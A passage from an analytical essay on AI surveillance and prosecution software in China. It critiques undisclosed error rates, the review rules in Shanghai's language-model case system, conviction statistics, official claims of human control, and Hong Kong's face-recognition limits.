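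His lawyer would have trouble challenging the assessment because, according to the academics, prosecutors told defendants only the final recommendation, not the data, models or accuracy figures behind it. If 80 of every 100 suspects whom the software rated as dangerous went on to flee or commit another crime while free, a judge would have good reason to take the rating seriously. If only 8 did, the lawyer could point out that the rating was usually wrong. Without that figure, he can only say that his client is harmless and hope the judge believes him despite the rating.

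Suppliers may have a legitimate interest in keeping their code secret from competitors, but this doesn't justify withholding error rates. Disclosing those rates would help a defendant without letting anyone copy the product.

Shanghai's prosecutors have a separate case-handling system based on language models. They began training a model in 2023 on more than 200,000 legal documents, and added DeepSeek in March 2025. The system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. If it recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, or it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior.

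Requiring an explanation can make a prosecutor reconsider letting off a friend. But in both examples the prosecutor wants to be more lenient than the software. If harsher choices don't need the same paperwork, a busy prosecutor has a reason to let the man's case go ahead even when the evidence is weak.

That decision matters a great deal, because few defendants win in court. Ryan and colleagues report 418 acquittals in 2024 and a conviction rate of 99.7 percent. The two figures don't fit together well. If 418 people were the remaining 0.3 percent, there would have been only

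418 / 0.003 ≈ 139,000

defendants, while Chinese prosecutors charge well over a million people a year. With a million defendants, 418 acquittals would mean a conviction rate of about 99.96 percent. The acquittals may cover only some kinds of cases, or the true rate may be even higher than the one in the report.

Neither rate measures how many innocent people courts convict, because prosecutors who dropped every weak case would also win nearly all the rest. But with so few acquittals, a defendant can't count on the trial to correct a mistake that police and prosecutors have both missed. Software that influences whom police and prosecutors arrest and charge can therefore affect the outcome more than software used in the courtroom.

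### The official defense and its critics

Chinese officials argue that AI saves lives, speeds up police work and leaves decisions to people. The claim about speed is the easiest to believe, since there is no reason to doubt that a camera can find a fugitive faster than a patrol. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognized a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. But the police chose this example, and a single success doesn't show how often the system stops the wrong person.

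*Beijing Review* cites earthquake warnings as its example of rescue. After a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in Sichuan in June 2026, more than two million phone users got an alert, some with a few seconds to take cover. These alerts are useful, but they have little to do with the cameras. They can reach everyone in an area without identifying anyone, so their success doesn't justify watching people in the street. The fall in recorded crime, which is also part of the official case, doesn't show that AI made the country safer.

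Officials also stress human control. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered all courts to adopt AI by 2025, but said that AI would never make rulings. Human control works only if the people reviewing the AI's output check it carefully. If 99 of 100 alerts are wrong, as in the earlier example of a city looking for ten people in a million, careful officers should reject nearly all of them. A force whose officers reject only one in ten isn't properly reviewing its alerts. Police could settle much of this dispute by publishing the rejection rate.

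In Xinjiang, superiors ordered police to follow the platform without question, so having a human involved didn't help. Ryan and colleagues think real oversight is "structurally impossible" in China because the Party controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an officer in Shanghai who hears about the sister can still send the man home, and nobody in the Party has an interest in stopping him. The argument is much more convincing for a protester or a Uyghur, whose release could get the officer into trouble.

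The academics also warn that the 206 System could be biased against ethnic minorities because it learns from old cases. This is plausible, but they infer it from the training data and don't measure it. Someone with access could test for it by changing only the suspect's ethnicity in a set of files. The academics did establish the system's secrecy, which keeps defendants from running such a test themselves.

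Human Rights Watch goes further and objects to collecting data on people whom nobody suspects of a crime, however accurate the software is. Its objection is about what a government should be allowed to know. In its study of the Xinjiang app, it concluded that much of the surveillance there seemed to break Chinese law as well as international guarantees of privacy and the presumption of innocence. The legal requirement that police collect only necessary data could also rule out a lot of surveillance in the rest of China if an independent court applied it.

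### Hong Kong's stricter promises

Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, offers an example of more specific limits. In November 2026, its police turned on face recognition across their SmartView network, which had more than 10,000 cameras by then. They want 60,000 by 2028. The police described their rules to the state newspaper Global Times (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

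Only a small number of trained officers may use face recognition, and they need a supervisor's approval each time. The system logs every use for later review. Officers must check whatever it flags and investigate by other means before they act. Police keep footage for at most 31 days and facial recognition data for at most 180 days.

The mainland's 30-day retention period is a minimum, while Hong Kong's 31-day period is a maximum. Under Hong Kong's rules, the facial data on the man outside the government office would be deleted within six months, but it is unclear from the police statement whether an officer's written note about him would also be deleted.

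Requiring approval for each use also makes it harder to search for people out of curiosity or to monitor everyone all the time. But the approval comes from another police officer, not a judge. The police list national security among the network's purposes, a category that in Hong Kong can include peaceful political activity. They also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls. Face recognition had been running for only two days when the police made the statement, so it is evidence only of what they promised.
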